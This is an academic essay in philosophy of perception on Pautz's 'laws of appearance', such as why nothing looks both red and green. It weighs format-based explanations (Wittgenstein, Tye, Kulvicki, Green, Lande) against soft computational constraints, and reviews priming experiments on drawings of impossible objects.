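# Format Constraints and Soft Computational Constraints on Representations: Ill-Formedness, Malfunction and Optimal Functioning

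## Representations, formats and the limits on how things can look

A representation is a state that represents the world as being a certain way, accurately or inaccurately. Beliefs are representations. On the view most popular among philosophers of perception today, perceptual experiences are too. But beliefs seem to be far less restricted than experiences. A person can suppose, for the sake of argument, that a tabletop is pure red all over and also pure green all over. A few people even believe such things. Meinongians, philosophers who hold that there are objects that do not exist, accept round squares and surfaces that are pure red and pure green at once. Yet no tabletop seems ever to have looked that way to anyone, and most people who consider the matter conclude that none could. The philosopher C. D. Broad raised the possibility in 1925 but dropped it at once because he supposed everyone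 would admit it was impossible.

Philosophers disagree about where this limit comes from. It may come partly from how the visual system builds its representations. Stating that possibility exactly requires a few terms.

### Content, vehicle and format

The content of a representation is how things would have to be for the representation to be accurate. Its vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries the content, such as ink on a page, charges in a memory chip or activity in a group of neurons. Different vehicles can carry the same content, as when a sentence is spoken and then written down.

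Only some features of a vehicle make a difference to the system that uses it. For example, word order affects how a reader interprets a sentence, but ink colour normally does not. Green (2024), in *Empirical Explanations of the Laws of Appearance*, calls a feature of a vehicle a "syntactic property" if it is not itself semantic, the system's computations are sensitive to it, and it helps determine whether the vehicle is well-formed. The standard examples are the parts of a representation and their arrangement. Green leaves open whether such properties are functional or physiological in a brain.

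A representation is well-formed if its system's rules of combination allow it. "Bob ate pizza" is well-formed in English and "Ate Bob pizza" is not, although the words are the same. Being ill-formed is different from being false or unlikely. "Bob ate the Moon" is both false and unlikely, but it is grammatical.

The format of a representational system is the set of principles that link the syntactic properties of its representations to their contents. Green illustrates this with the number 53, which is written "53" in Arabic numerals and "110101" in binary. The Arabic numeral breaks the number into five tens and three ones, while the binary numeral breaks it into powers of two (32 + 16 + 4 + 1). A format can also rule out certain strings. Binary has no digit "2", so "1201" is ill-formed rather than a binary numeral for the wrong number.

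Formats can be broadly classed as discursive, iconic or analog. A discursive format resembles language, while an iconic format is more like a picture, in that parts of the vehicle represent parts of the scene. In an analog format, on one common definition, some magnitude of the vehicle rises or falls steadily with the magnitude it represents, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer does with temperature. Many philosophers think perception is largely iconic or analog and thought largely discursive, which is one reason to look to format to explain why people can think things they cannot see.

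### Three laws of appearance

The philosopher Adam Pautz calls the apparent limits on experience "laws of appearance". He first raised the puzzle about them in *Experiences Are Representations* (2017) and developed it in *The puzzle of the laws of appearance* (2020). Pautz (2021), a chapter in *The Representational View*, states six of these laws, and three matter most here.

The Exclusion Law holds that no one can have an experience that represents a single surface as having two distinct pure colours, or a single object as having two distinct shapes. For example, nothing can look both pure red and pure green, or both round and square. A purple cloth fits the law because, as Pautz points out, it looks to have one further colour that resembles both pure red and pure blue, rather than looking to have both of those colours. The law allows a surface to look both scarlet and red, since scarlet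 is a way of being red. Green therefore states the law for colours, or shapes, at the same level of specificity, and treats the Colour and Shape Exclusion Laws separately.

According to Berkeley's Law, nothing can look coloured without also looking to take up space in some way, and nothing can look to have a shape without some visible difference in quality, such as a white disc against black. The law is named after George Berkeley, who wrote in 1709 that he could not conceive of colour without visible extension. Morgan, in *What the Senses Cannot ‘Say’*, suggests looking at a red apple, attending to the red, and trying to take away its spread. Nothing of the colour seems to remain. Morgan argues that stars and the specks of light that drift across closed eyes are not exceptions, because they seem very small rather than without size. If they had no apparent size, it would be hard to understand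 how they could seem to cover anything behind them.

According to the Perspectival Law, visual experience always presents things from a point of view. Someone can believe merely that there is a cube somewhere in the world, but cannot have a visual experience with only that content. A cube that someone sees must appear to be somewhere in relation to the viewer, and must have an apparent shape from the viewer's position, just as a tilted penny looks round but also presents an ellipse.

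### Why the laws trouble representationalism

Representationalism is the view that what it is like to have an experience is nothing over and above the experience's representing certain contents. Its great advantage is how it explains hallucination. Buddy Burmester, who had lost vision in old age, hallucinated purple flowers so vivid and lasting that he could draw them in detail. Representationalism does not require that a flower, or any other purple, flower-shaped thing, was in front of him. His experience represented such a thing, but none existed. Pautz calls this feature of the view "existence-neutrality", meaning that something can appear to be F even if nothing in the vicinity is F.

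The same feature makes the Exclusion Law hard to explain. If a flower can appear where there is no flower, the fact that there are no round squares does not explain why one should not appear. Adding that experiences are representational states does not help, because beliefs are too, and they have no such restriction.

Sense-datum theory, which G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell defended in the early twentieth century, offers an explanation of why nothing can appear both round and square. According to the theory, whenever something appears to be F, the perceiver is aware of an item, a sense datum, that really is F. So if something appeared both round and square, there would have to be a sense datum that was both round and square. Since nothing can be both, nothing can appear to be both.

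Few philosophers accept this explanation, because it requires sense data, which are not part of the physical world and are hard to locate. Sense data would also have to be strangely incomplete. Pautz (2024), in *Perception and illusion*, asks how many petals the sense datum would have if Burmester's flower were blurred and dreamlike. But without sense data this explanation is no longer available, so representationalists need another one.

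Speaks (2022) argues in *Pautz on the laws of appearance, internalism, and color realism* that this debt is smaller than it looks, because sense-datum theory explains much less than the full list of laws. With Berkeley's Law, for example, even if every coloured sense datum must have a location, it does not follow that the location must appear in the experience. According to the theory itself, sense data have properties that never appear, such as being mental. Defenders of sense data would therefore need a further principle linking having a location to appearing to have one, and that principle looks as unexplained as the law itself. The theory has a clear advantage only in explaining the Exclusion Law.

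Even that advantage depends on the Exclusion Law having no exceptions, and a single real exception would count against sense-datum theory. Speaks observes that if anyone ever had an experience with an impossible content, the theory would seem to require an impossible object, whereas representationalism could accommodate the experience.

Speaks also sketches how representationalists could derive the law. Suppose the content of an experience is the set of possible worlds in which things are as they appear. An impossible content is then the empty set. Adding another claim, such as that it is raining in Lima, still gives the empty set, so "this is round and square" and "this is round and square, and it is raining in Lima" have the same content. An experience that represents a conjunction presumably represents each conjunct. So if something looked round and square to someone, their experience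 would also represent that it is raining in Lima and, by the same reasoning, every other claim. No experience does that, so nothing can look round and square.

The derivation is valid, but Speaks concedes that its starting assumption is weak, and Pautz gives a counterexample to that assumption. A grid of dots can look grouped into rows and then into columns. The experience changes, but exactly the same possible worlds would make it accurate before and after, so its content must be more finely structured than a set of worlds. If contents are structured in this way, the conclusion no longer follows.

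### Could the laws have been otherwise?

What counts as an adequate explanation depends on how strong the laws are. Pautz distinguishes two positions. Necessitism holds that at least some of the laws are metaphysically necessary, like truths of mathematics, and so apply to every possible perceiver. Contingentism holds that all of them are contingent laws of psychology, which might fail in other creatures or in humans under unusual conditions. A Necessitist has to explain why no possible creature could see a round square, whereas a Contingentist only has to explain why people do not, which some fact about the human visual system is bound to do.

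Pautz defends Necessitism about the Exclusion Law with an argument from parity. Everyone accepts that, necessarily, if someone has experiences of blue, purple and green, the experience of blue is more like the experience of purple than like the experience of green. They accept this without proof, because it is plausible in itself. According to Pautz, the claim that no one could experience a surface as both pure blue and pure green is just as plausible in itself, so it would be inconsistent to treat only the first claim as necessary.

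Ned Block and Jeff Speaks both reply that the sense of impossibility reflects a limit of imagination. Block (2023), in *The Border between Seeing and Thinking*, holds that some of the supposed laws "are not truths at all". They seem true because people test them by trying to visualize an exception, and normal perception shapes what people can imagine. Speaks (2017), in *Précis of The Phenomenal and the Representational* and the replies to critics printed with it, compares perception with belief. A nine-year-old can believe many things about the Harry Potter books but nothing about the incompleteness of arithmetic, because the child does not yet have the concepts. Limits on perception might likewise reflect the perceptual capacities a creature happens to have. An alien sense could perhaps represent shapes without any orientation towards the perceiver, and the human inability to imagine such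 a sense would be poor evidence that it is impossible.

That example makes it easier to accept that the Perspectival Law is contingent. It helps much less with the Exclusion Law, because looking round and looking square are already familiar and only their combination seems absurd. Pautz argues that failure of imagination cannot be what convinces people that a round-and-square appearance is impossible, since people also cannot imagine what echolocation is like for a bat, yet no one infers that bats have no such experience. Anyone who dismisses the intuition about exclusion as a failure of imagination should also dismiss the one about resemblance, which hardly anyone is prepared to do.

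Pautz concedes, however, that Berkeley's Law may fail in patient MS, whose brain damage destroyed his experience of colour but spared some perception of form. The case for Necessitism then depends almost entirely on the Exclusion Law.

Green offers the Contingentist a better explanation of the intuition. Suppose Mary has a six-sided die and a ten-sided die, picks one, and rolls it a hundred times without getting more than six. Anyone would conclude that she rolled the six-sided die, since the chance of such a run with a fair ten-sided die is 0.6 to the hundredth power, far below one in a billion billion. People may reason in the same way about experience. They have had countless experiences of shape, have never noticed one that broke the Exclusion Law, and take these experiences to be a fair sample of their kind, so they conclude that no experience of that kind could break it. The account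 also covers the bats, because echolocation is a different kind of experience, of which human beings have no sample, and so they draw no conclusion about it. Green thinks the inference goes wrong because some of the sampled experiences did break the law, by margins too small to notice, as experiments on perceived shape suggest.

Pautz objects that belief in the Exclusion Law does not rest on sampling. People have to look at many emeralds before they have reason to think that all emeralds are green, but they can see by reflection alone that nothing that looks round also looks square. This is a good objection to the claim that induction justifies the belief, but Green's proposal is about what causes the belief. People who reflect on the question have already spent a lifetime seeing shapes, and a belief formed from that experience without deliberate counting might well feel like the result of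 pure reflection.

The parity argument also has a gap, because the claims about resemblance and exclusion may feel equally certain and still have different grounds. The resemblance claim is about how experiences of three colours compare, whatever system produces them. The exclusion claim is that two contents can never occur together in one experience, and whether they can might well depend on the mechanism that combines them.

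Necessitism could be true even if a feature of human vision explained a law. If every possible perceiver had to share that feature, the law would be necessary, even though scientists had to discover why. Block, for example, holds that an iconic format is part of what makes a state perceptual. But many of the features that might explain the laws seem to be accidents of human biology, and an explanation based on those features would favour Contingentism.

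Two main kinds of constraint within the visual system could explain why a surface doesn't look red and green at once. One is a rule of format. If each cell of a visual array had room for only one colour symbol, as Michael Tye has proposed, representing a surface as both red and green would require an ill-formed representation. The other is a soft constraint, such as a strong expectation that two estimates of the same property will agree. The system can override a soft constraint in unusual conditions without producing anything ill-formed.

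## Format constraints: what a single representation cannot say

Ordinary logical notation lets us write that a spot is red and that the same spot is blue at the same moment. In *Some Remarks on Logical Form* (1929), Wittgenstein called this a defect. He thought the syntax of a perfect notation would prevent anyone from forming the combined statement. He was writing about symbols, not vision, but format explanations of the Exclusion Law rely on the same idea that a notation may have no way to express a certain content.

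### Room for only one colour

Wittgenstein wanted to analyse statements into atomic propositions, which contain no simpler statements. He had earlier held that no atomic proposition could exclude another. Statements of degree were a problem for this view because they can exclude each other. If it is eighty degrees outside, it is not also ninety. Similarly, one shade of colour cannot have two degrees of brightness.

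Wittgenstein concluded that statements of degree cannot be analysed any further, and therefore that some atomic propositions do exclude one another. He had once thought that statements of degree were complex, so that "E has two degrees of brightness" might mean "E has one degree of brightness, and E has one degree of brightness". But repeating a statement adds nothing to it, so the conjunction still gives E only one degree. If the two degrees are instead different units, b′ and b″, then one could ask which unit something with just one degree of brightness has, which is absurd.

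To show how, Wittgenstein wrote "R P T" for the statement that colour R is at place P in the visual field at time T, and "B P T" for the same statement about colour B. He suggested that the gap in "( ) P T" has room for only one colour, as a chair has room for only one person. He used a truth table to distinguish this from contradiction. The table for "p and q" has four rows, one for each way of making the two parts true or false. If "R P T and B P T" were a contradiction, the row in which both parts are true would stay in the table, marked "false". Wittgenstein deleted that row because keeping it would count the combination as a possibility.

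He never wrote the rules of syntax needed for this, since he thought they had to wait for a complete analysis of the phenomena. In his sample notation, he imagined a pair of axes drawn across the visual field and wrote "[6–9, 3–8] R" for a red patch that lies between 6 and 9 on one axis and between 3 and 8 on the other. The notation itself allows a second line that gives the same patch a different colour, so a separate rule would be needed to forbid it.

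According to an editor's note to the Polish translation, *Kilka uwag o formie logicznej* (1997), Wittgenstein wrote the paper for a joint meeting of two British philosophical societies, spoke there about infinity in mathematics instead, and later called the text worthless. Historians usually say that the problem of colour exclusion drove him from his early philosophy towards his later one. *Wittgenstein on Colour Exclusion* instead treats his second thoughts about colour as a consequence of that change.

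Fei (2022), in *How the Laws of Appearance Lie*, applies Wittgenstein's answers to Pautz's puzzle. Fei holds that "A is both red and green" is a logical impossibility, not a phenomenological one, and that a theory of perception does not have to explain all of the laws together. Fei may be right about the proposition, but people can believe logical impossibilities, as the Meinongians do, so we need a further explanation of why nobody sees them.

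### Tye's array

In *Filling In and the Nature of Visual Experience*, Michael Tye (2020) looks for that further explanation in the structure of visual experience, asking whether visual experiences are more like drawn pictures or incomplete descriptions. He argues that the good reason to prefer pictures is that experiences obey the laws of appearance, and that neither introspection nor the fact that vision can be blurry settles the question. His case for pictures therefore depends largely on whether a picture-like format would explain those laws.

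Tye's format is an array, in the computer scientist's sense. Each cell is dedicated to one line of sight, and neighbouring cells to neighbouring lines. A cell contains simple symbols for what lies in its direction, such as the colour and distance of a tiny patch of surface and whether part of an edge runs across it. The array represents an object's shape through the directions, distances and orientations of its visible surfaces. For example, a circle seen at a slant and an oval seen head-on might occupy the same cells, but the symbols for distance or orientation in those cells would differ.

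In Tye's explanation of the Exclusion Law, each cell has only one symbol for colour. If that symbol represents pure blue, it cannot also represent bluish green, so nothing can look both colours at once. Nothing can look both cubical and spherical, because the symbols for edges would have to be inconsistent. Tye finds no parallel explanation for descriptions.

Green, in *Empirical Explanations of the Laws of Appearance*, objects that the crucial restriction does not follow from the definition of an array. Suppose the top left cell in a block of four contains the symbols "2 m away", "glossy", "pure blue" and "bluish green", while each of the other three contains symbols for a distance, a finish and a single colour. The top left cell represents one patch as having two colours, yet the array satisfies Tye's definition, since its cells are dedicated to lines of sight and hold symbols for local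 features. A cell already has to hold several symbols to represent a surface as glossy, blue and two metres away, so an extra symbol is not in itself a fault.

Tye says that the explanation needs further elaboration, and an obvious way to provide it is to add the one-symbol restriction to the definition. Programmers often do something similar when they give each record in a table a single field for colour, but a table with two such fields per record would still be an array. Green calls the restriction a brute limit on how much a cell can store. Adding it secures the Exclusion Law by restating the law for cells, and distance and orientation would each need the same treatment.

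### Codes that exclude each other

Green finds a better version of the explanation in John Kulvicki's 2015 work on maps. On a simple map of the Earth, blue areas represent water and green areas represent land. No part of the map can be both blue and green all over, just as no part of the Earth is both water and land. The mapmaker has used incompatible colors to represent incompatible properties. Kulvicki calls this the incompatibility constraint.

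On a map that marks water with W and land with L, a careless printer could put both letters in the same square, just as one cell of Tye's array could hold two colour symbols. This mistake is impossible on a map that uses colours, because printing green over blue would produce a third colour, which would mean something else or nothing.

Hopkins (2023), in *Design & Syntax in Pictures*, explains that on Kulvicki's account the colours on such a map form a group, and every location on a well-formed map has some colour from the group. A place that is not blue must therefore be green, so a reader can take the absence of blue to mean the absence of water. Sentences do not support this kind of inference; "Lake Geneva is deep", for example, implies nothing about any other lake.

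To apply the idea to vision, Green states three conditions on a visual array:

1. Each cell stands for some direction or region of the visual field.
2. No two cells stand for the same direction or region.
3. The syntactic properties of a cell exclude each other if and only if the properties they represent exclude each other.

The second condition stops two cells from giving different colours to the same place, and the third stops a single cell from doing so. It is enough that the states that represent red and green cannot occur together in one cell; nothing in the brain has to be red or green. Similarly, a mercury thermometer cannot represent eighty degrees and ninety degrees at once, because the mercury cannot stand at two heights. The thermometer therefore needs no additional rule of the kind that Wittgenstein wanted for statements about temperature.

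Only half of the third condition is needed to explain the Exclusion Law. This half says that colours that exclude each other always have codes that exclude each other, so no cell can represent a place as both red and green. The other half says that codes exclude each other only when the properties do, which is meant to let the system express everything it should. A map with blue for water and green for forest would violate this half, since a mangrove swamp is both and the map would have no way to show one. Green mentions that some people may find the condition too strict, because a visual system might have two incompatible codes for the same value. Dropping the second half would allow for that without affecting the explanation of the law.

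This account partly answers a question Pautz raises about binding. When someone watches a moving blue ball, the brain may represent its colour and motion in different areas and then bind the two representations together. Pautz asks why some possible creature could not bind representations of red and green in the same way. According to Green, codes for colour and motion are compatible, so the system can freely attribute both to one thing, whereas codes for two colours are incompatible. But this explanation applies only to creatures whose visual arrays meet the three conditions, and Pautz was asking about every possible perceiver. It also does not cover binding across two arrays.

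### Pictures and syntax

Green also discusses a proposal by Mark Sainsbury, who compares experience with pictures. A painter cannot make one patch of a canvas show something as both pure green and pure blue, so pictures, like experience, seem to have an exclusion law. If facts about the medium explain the law for pictures, then facts about the vehicles of vision might explain the law for experience.

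Sainsbury accepts that perceptual representations are not literally pictures, which weakens the comparison. Pautz points out that only literal pictures would explain the law, and there are none in the head. In the weaker sense of "iconic", parts of the vehicle represent parts of the scene. This implies nothing about which features can go together, even if each part represents several features at once. Green therefore prefers the comparison with maps, since a map need not have the properties it represents.

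*Pictorial syntax* (Lande, 2023) discusses an older doubt about whether the law for pictures is syntactic. The philosopher Flint Schier held that pictures have no grammatical rules. On his view, a picture cannot be red and blue all over because of a law of nature or metaphysics, so grammar is not needed to explain it. The same could be said of the map. No one can print a region that is entirely blue and entirely green, so no one can produce an ill-formed map that breaks the rule. A rule that people can break on paper would be a clearer example of a format constraint.

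Researchers in computer vision have built "image grammars", which list the basic elements of a class of images and the rules for combining them. Lande illustrates format constraints with a toy grammar for line drawings of solid blocks. Its basic elements are straight lines, which meet at junctions shaped like a fork, an arrow, an L or a T. Junctions enclose regions, and neighbouring regions make up bodies. One rule is that every line must belong to exactly two junctions, one at each end. Anyone can draw a line with a loose end, but a drawing that contains one is ill-formed in this system.

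The grammar also separates ill-formed drawings from drawings of impossible objects. The "blivet" is a figure that seems to have three round prongs at one end and two square ones at the other. According to Lande, it is well-formed because it obeys the rule about lines, but it depicts no scene in the system's range. A single line in it would have to depict an edge both as convex and as hiding a surface behind it, and the rules of interpretation allow each line only one kind of edge.

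Lande's main argument that viewers use such a grammar is that it helps explain how people interpret drawings. In the toy system, a line can depict any of three kinds of edge, so three separate lines could depict 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. Yet when three lines meet in a fork, a competent viewer finds only a few ways to interpret them. Treating the fork as a unit, rather than as three separate lines, explains why.

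Lande replies to Schier that a picture is well-formed or ill-formed only relative to a system. A stick figure is ill-formed as a block drawing but may be well-formed in a system of its own. Even so, it can be hard to tell which pictures belong to a system. An image of random noise does not look like a photograph, but with some imagination one could take it for a photograph of a blizzard. It might be well-formed but unexpected, or ill-formed but still interpretable. Lande regards this as an open empirical question. Investigators face the same uncertainty with the visual system, where they have to distinguish rules from strong expectations.

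Hopkins is more doubtful about pictorial syntax. He questions Kulvicki's extension of the map account to photographs. For black-and-white pictures, the account implies that a given shade of grey always represents the same luminance, meaning the amount of light that reaches the eye from a surface. Hopkins tests this with Edward Adelson's checkershadow illusion, a picture of a checkerboard partly in shadow. Two of its squares are the same grey on the page, but one looks much darker than the other. A second version joins them with bars of the same grey, which makes the match on the page obvious. Hopkins still cannot see the two depicted squares as sending equal amounts of light to the eye.

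Hopkins holds that pictures depict only what suitable viewers can see in them. If so, the two patches do not depict equal luminances, although they are the same shade. Kulvicki could reply that a patch's apparent shade determines its content. But the apparent shade seems to depend partly on seeing one of the squares as lying in shadow, so a viewer would have to understand some of the picture's content before identifying its syntax. Hopkins suggests replacing syntax with "design", the visible features of a picture that lead viewers to see in it what they do. The same feature might lead them to see plants in one part of a picture and a shadow in another. He concludes only that the simplest rule-based account probably fails even for basic pictorial content, and that design may be able to explain that content instead.

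Lande also denies that such thin content has to be the core of what pictures mean, and argues that no one has ruled out a role for grammar in how viewers come to recognize things in pictures. Hopkins's example shows that a mark's content can depend on its surroundings, but not that pictures lack rules of combination, since what a line depicts in Lande's toy grammar also depends on the junctions it belongs to.

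If Hopkins is right about what pictures can depict, however, Sainsbury's analogy may reverse the order of explanation. Perhaps no picture depicts a surface as both pure green and pure blue because no viewer could see such a surface in it. The law for pictures would then depend on the law for experience and could not help to explain it. A format explanation of vision would still be possible, because Hopkins's argument relies on people looking at pictures and communicating with them, and nobody looks at the arrays in their own visual system.

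### From one array to a whole experience

Suppose that human vision does contain arrays that meet Green's three conditions. Green argues that this would still not be enough to explain the Exclusion Law. The argument can be set out in steps:

1. An array that meets the conditions cannot represent one place as having two incompatible colours, or a surface as having two incompatible shapes.
2. Visual experience gets its content from the representations that underlie it.
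3. Experience must therefore obey the same limit if all of its content comes from one such array.
4. But its content probably comes from several representations, some of which may not be arrays.
5. A limit that holds within each representation need not hold between them.
6. The limit on arrays therefore does not explain why experience obeys the Exclusion Law.

Green calls the condition in the third step, that a single array underlies experience, the "uniqueness assumption". Maps illustrate the fifth step. If one cartographer knows about an island in the Pacific and another does not, the first will show land where the second shows water, yet both maps may be well-formed.

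Morgan observes that a single visual experience of a round cube seems incoherent, but that a creature could have one experience of a thing as round and another of it as cubical, perhaps one by sight and one by touch. Green gives the everyday example of a mug that looks cylindrical, but that someone finds to have a flat back when they grasp it. Few people would call this combination of experiences impossible. It is an open question whether vision alone also contains separate representations that could disagree.

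There is considerable evidence that perception uses object-centred representations of shape. These describe a shape in relation to the object's own axes, such as an axis of symmetry, and stay roughly the same from different viewpoints. An array like Tye's is viewer-centred. It represents how far away the visible surfaces are and how they are turned relative to the viewer, so its contents change greatly when the viewer moves. One kind of object-centred representation, which resembles a stick figure, specifies the object's outline by its position around a skeleton of axes. Green cites experiments in which people relied on such skeletons to discriminate shapes despite changes in orientation and surface features, and brain-imaging work which found that visual areas code for skeletal structure in much the same way from different viewpoints. A representation of this kind may be organized more like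 a branching tree than like an array.

Green's most accessible evidence is a comparison between a triangle and a square. Rotating an isosceles triangle by 45 degrees makes it look somewhat different, but the same rotation changes a square's appearance more, because it now looks like a diamond. A viewer-centred code alone does not explain this difference, since both figures change in viewer-centred terms. Green's explanation is that the visual system also describes each figure relative to an axis of symmetry, and prefers the axis closest to vertical. The triangle has only one axis of symmetry, so its object-centred description stays the same when it turns. The square has several, so after the rotation a different axis is closest to vertical and the visual system produces a new description.

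A 1988 experiment by Glyn Humphreys and Philip Quinlan fits this account. Seeing an isosceles triangle primed people to process the same triangle rotated by 45 degrees, but seeing a square did not prime its rotated counterpart. Priming reveals how the visual system processes a figure and may not reveal what the figure looks like. The claim that both codes contribute to experience therefore depends more on how the rotated figures look, and on Green's view that the two codes together best explain their appearance.

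Green argues that codes with such different ingredients can still conflict, because they need not represent different things. The phrases "closed figure with three angles" and "closed figure with three sides" each mention something that the other does not, but both specify the same shape. Viewer-centred and object-centred codes could likewise specify one shape by different means. If their descriptions can match, they can also conflict, and experiments on adults suggest that they sometimes do.

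On one theory of how people represent orientation, the visual system links the two codes by matching an axis of the object to an axis of the viewer and recording the direction and size of the angle between them. When someone looks at a tilted triangle, the system might match the triangle's axis of symmetry to the viewer's vertical. This could explain why the two aspects of the triangle's appearance seem to belong to a single thing. But the link concerns only how the axes are aligned, not whether the two descriptions give the triangle the same angles, so the descriptions could still disagree.

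The evidence about colour is less damaging to the format explanation. Some researchers distinguish a system that recovers surface colours from one that uses colour to find edges. The second system plausibly represents relations such as "redder than". Patients with cerebral achromatopsia, such as patient MS, lose the first ability but keep part of the second. Green concludes that a single array probably does not underlie all colour experience.

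The Exclusion Law, however, is about the colours of surfaces, not relations between them. If the first system produces just one array, the format of that array might explain why no surface looks both red and green, whatever the second system does. Green acknowledges this reply but answers that it would leave similar principles unexplained. Nothing would prevent A from looking pure blue and B from looking pure green while B also looked bluer than A, which seems just as impossible. This is a good reason to want a more general explanation, but it does not refute the format explanation of the Exclusion Law. The case against relying on format alone is therefore stronger for shape than for colour.

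Defenders of the format explanation could also accept that early vision uses many representations, but claim that all of these feed into one final array, a "master icon", on which experience depends. They might appeal to the psychologist Anne Treisman's feature integration theory, which holds that early vision records features such as redness, blueness and verticality in separate maps that feed into a master map of locations. If the master map obeyed the incompatibility constraint and were the only basis of experience, the Exclusion Law would follow.

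Green gives two reasons why Treisman's theory cannot support this reply. First, later evidence has cast doubt on its claims that features are bound together at a single stage and that binding requires attention. Second, even if the theory is true, its master map represents only how much each unattended place stands out, not which features are there. Yet people seem to see some particular colours and shapes outside the focus of attention. Those parts of experience would have to come from the earlier maps, and nothing in the format of a redness map and a blueness map stops both from marking the same place.

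These objections apply to Treisman's master map, but some later stage of vision might still combine everything a person sees, including what lies outside attention, into a single array. Green allows that the uniqueness assumption could be correct, but sees little reason to accept it without a convincing argument.

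## Telling an impossible representation from one that is hard to form

If a format explanation of the Exclusion Law is right, human vision cannot represent a surface as both red and green. But investigators cannot inspect a rule of format directly. They can observe only that people fail to see something, which can happen for many reasons. Nobody sees ultraviolet light, for example, or takes in the exact shapes of a hundred leaves at a glance, and neither failure has to involve a rule of combination. Defenders of a format constraint therefore need evidence that the missing representation would be ill-formed, not just hard to form.

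### What can, cannot and must occur together

*Mental structures* (Lande, 2020) describes how vision scientists look for such evidence. A mental state's "distributional properties" are the facts about which other states it can, cannot or must occur with in a given system. The Exclusion Law is a claim about these properties, since it rules out certain appearances occurring together.

According to Lande, a state's structure normally determines its distributional properties. A complex representation is made up of smaller representations, called constituents, and each way of combining them imposes requirements they must meet. Researchers can therefore infer structure from distribution. If people can never represent A without representing B, the representation of B may be a constituent of the representation of A. If estimates of B and C vary independently, B and C probably have separate representations.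 If the constituents of some kind of representation always stand in a certain relation, a rule of combination may require that relation.

In a 2007 study by Gheorghiu and Kingdom, people stared at wavy contours and then judged the shape of another one. The width of the first curves affected only how wide the new curves looked, and their height affected only how tall the new curves looked. If vision had recorded only the ratio of width to height, changing one should also have affected how the other looked. Lande concludes that vision represents width and height separately.

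In *Compositionality in perception*, Lande compares rules of combination to the physical laws that determine which molecules are possible. On this view, an ill-formed perceptual representation is one that cannot occur, other things being equal. A single clear occurrence would therefore show that the supposed rule does not exist. Failing to find the representation is much weaker evidence for the rule, since a well-formed representation may also never occur.

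One of the rules Lande proposes in *Contours of Vision* closely resembles two laws of appearance. The rule treats the representation of a short piece of contour as a list of features, such as its position, orientation and size. The list must include a position and can include only one feature of each type. So "top, vertical, black" is well-formed, while "top, vertical, horizontal" is not. The position requirement is similar to Berkeley's Law. The limit of one feature per type would do for pieces of contour what the condition on incompatible codes in *Empirical Explanations of the Laws of Appearance* does for the cells of an array.

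One part of this rule has better evidence than the other. Experiments have found that people who can identify an item's orientation or colour also know at least roughly where it is, which supports the requirement of a position. Other experiments show that features are represented separately. For example, people shown a black vertical line and a white tilted one sometimes report a white vertical line and a black tilted one. But neither finding explains why a line never looks both vertical and horizontal. A strong expectation that each line has one orientation would have the same effect as the rule.

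### Parts, cues and other causes of failure

Lande claims that, "other things being equal", structure determines distribution, and discusses two main kinds of exception. Some arise from physical limits on the senses, which explain why people cannot see ultraviolet light or compare the sizes of molecules. Others arise from limits on general resources such as attention, memory and time. If a structural theory wrongly predicts that people can form some representation, its defenders can appeal to such limits only if they have independent evidence for them. Likewise, anyone who attributes a missing representation to structure has to show that these limits are not responsible.

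Lande's main example of evidence for constituents is a 2004 experiment by Habak, Wilkinson and colleagues. People judged whether an outline differed from a perfect circle while a smaller outline inside it and a larger one around it served as masks. When the masks' bumps and dents lined up with those of the middle outline, people found its shape much harder to make out, especially if the masks' curves were pronounced. When the curves did not line up, people did about as well as they did without masks. This pattern held when the brightness of the masks changed. It also held when the masks were built from tiny lines at right angles to the contour, which changed the local edges but preserved the overall curves.

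These results suggest that representing an outline requires representing how its segments curve. Lande argues that the representations of curvature are parts of the representation of shape, and not just cues that vision uses to work out the shape. Vision can usually do without any particular cue. For example, people can recognize the same outline from a continuous line, a pattern of dots or a pattern of motion. But curvature seems to matter in every case. This is what one would expect if the representation of an outline is made up of representations of its curved segments, because disrupting the parts would disrupt the whole. The dependence is also specific. Unlike a blindfold, which stops people from seeing any shape, disrupting a particular set of curves affects the shape that depends on them.

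This is a good argument, but it does not establish that representing a shape strictly requires representing its curvature. The masks only made shapes harder to discriminate. Vision might always calculate curvature on the way to shape and then store the shape in another form. Masking would then have the same effect, although curvature would not be a constituent of the final representation. Lande thinks vision is unlikely to depend on a single route like this because it can usually reach the same state in several ways. This reply makes constituents the better explanation of the masking results but does not rule out the alternative. Some psychologists doubt that behaviour can ever separate structure from processing.

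### The dispute over impossible objects

The difference between a representation that cannot be formed and one that is hard to form matters most in a dispute about drawings of impossible objects. These line drawings look like solid blocks, but their surfaces and edges could not fit together in three dimensions.

In *Implicit Memory for Possible and Impossible Objects*, Schacter, Cooper and colleagues (1991) tested whether seeing such a drawing once helps people classify it later. In the basic procedure, students looked at drawings of ten possible and ten impossible objects for five seconds each and judged whether each object faced left or right. They then saw these drawings and twenty new ones for a tenth of a second each and classified each object as possible or impossible. Priming in this test means classifying the studied drawings more accurately than the new ones.

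Only the possible objects showed priming. Across eighteen conditions, some of them from earlier experiments, people correctly classified 77 per cent of the possible objects they had studied and 64 per cent of the new ones. For impossible objects, the figures were 64 per cent for studied objects and 65 per cent for new ones.

Poor memory for the impossible objects does not explain the difference. In one experiment, students who went through the study list four times recognized 80 per cent of the impossible objects on a separate recognition test, and wrongly claimed to recognize 18 per cent of the new ones. Students who went through the list once recognized only 65 per cent of the possible objects, and wrongly claimed to recognize 24 per cent of the new ones. Yet the possible objects showed priming after one viewing, while the impossible objects showed none after four. Adding a different study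 task or making all the drawings the same size did not produce priming for impossible objects either.

Schacter and colleagues concluded that priming on this test depends on a stored description of an object's whole three-dimensional structure. They argued that vision cannot settle on such a description of an impossible object because no consistent one exists, so people who later recognize the drawing must rely on something else, such as a memory of its most noticeable parts. Lande interprets this as the structural claim that vision can represent the parts of an impossible object but cannot combine these representations into a whole.

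However, Schacter and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the system "either cannot compute, or has great difficulty computing" a representation of the whole object. Only the first possibility would involve a format constraint. The second is a serious alternative, because a lack of priming can simply mean that people had too little time. In one of their experiments, even possible objects, whose descriptions are presumably well-formed, showed no priming after a single one-second look at each drawing, with 66 per cent correct for studied objects and 65 per cent for new ones. After five such looks, the figures were 78 and 68 per cent.

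Carrasco and Seamon (1996), in *Priming Impossible Figures in the Object Decision Test*, argued that the important difference between the drawings was complexity. They found that the impossible objects used in the earlier research looked more complex than the possible ones. They therefore put together one set of drawings in which both kinds looked equally complex, and another in which the impossible objects looked much more complex. Impossible objects showed priming only in the matched set. According to Lande, priming in that set was as strong for impossible objects as for possible ones.

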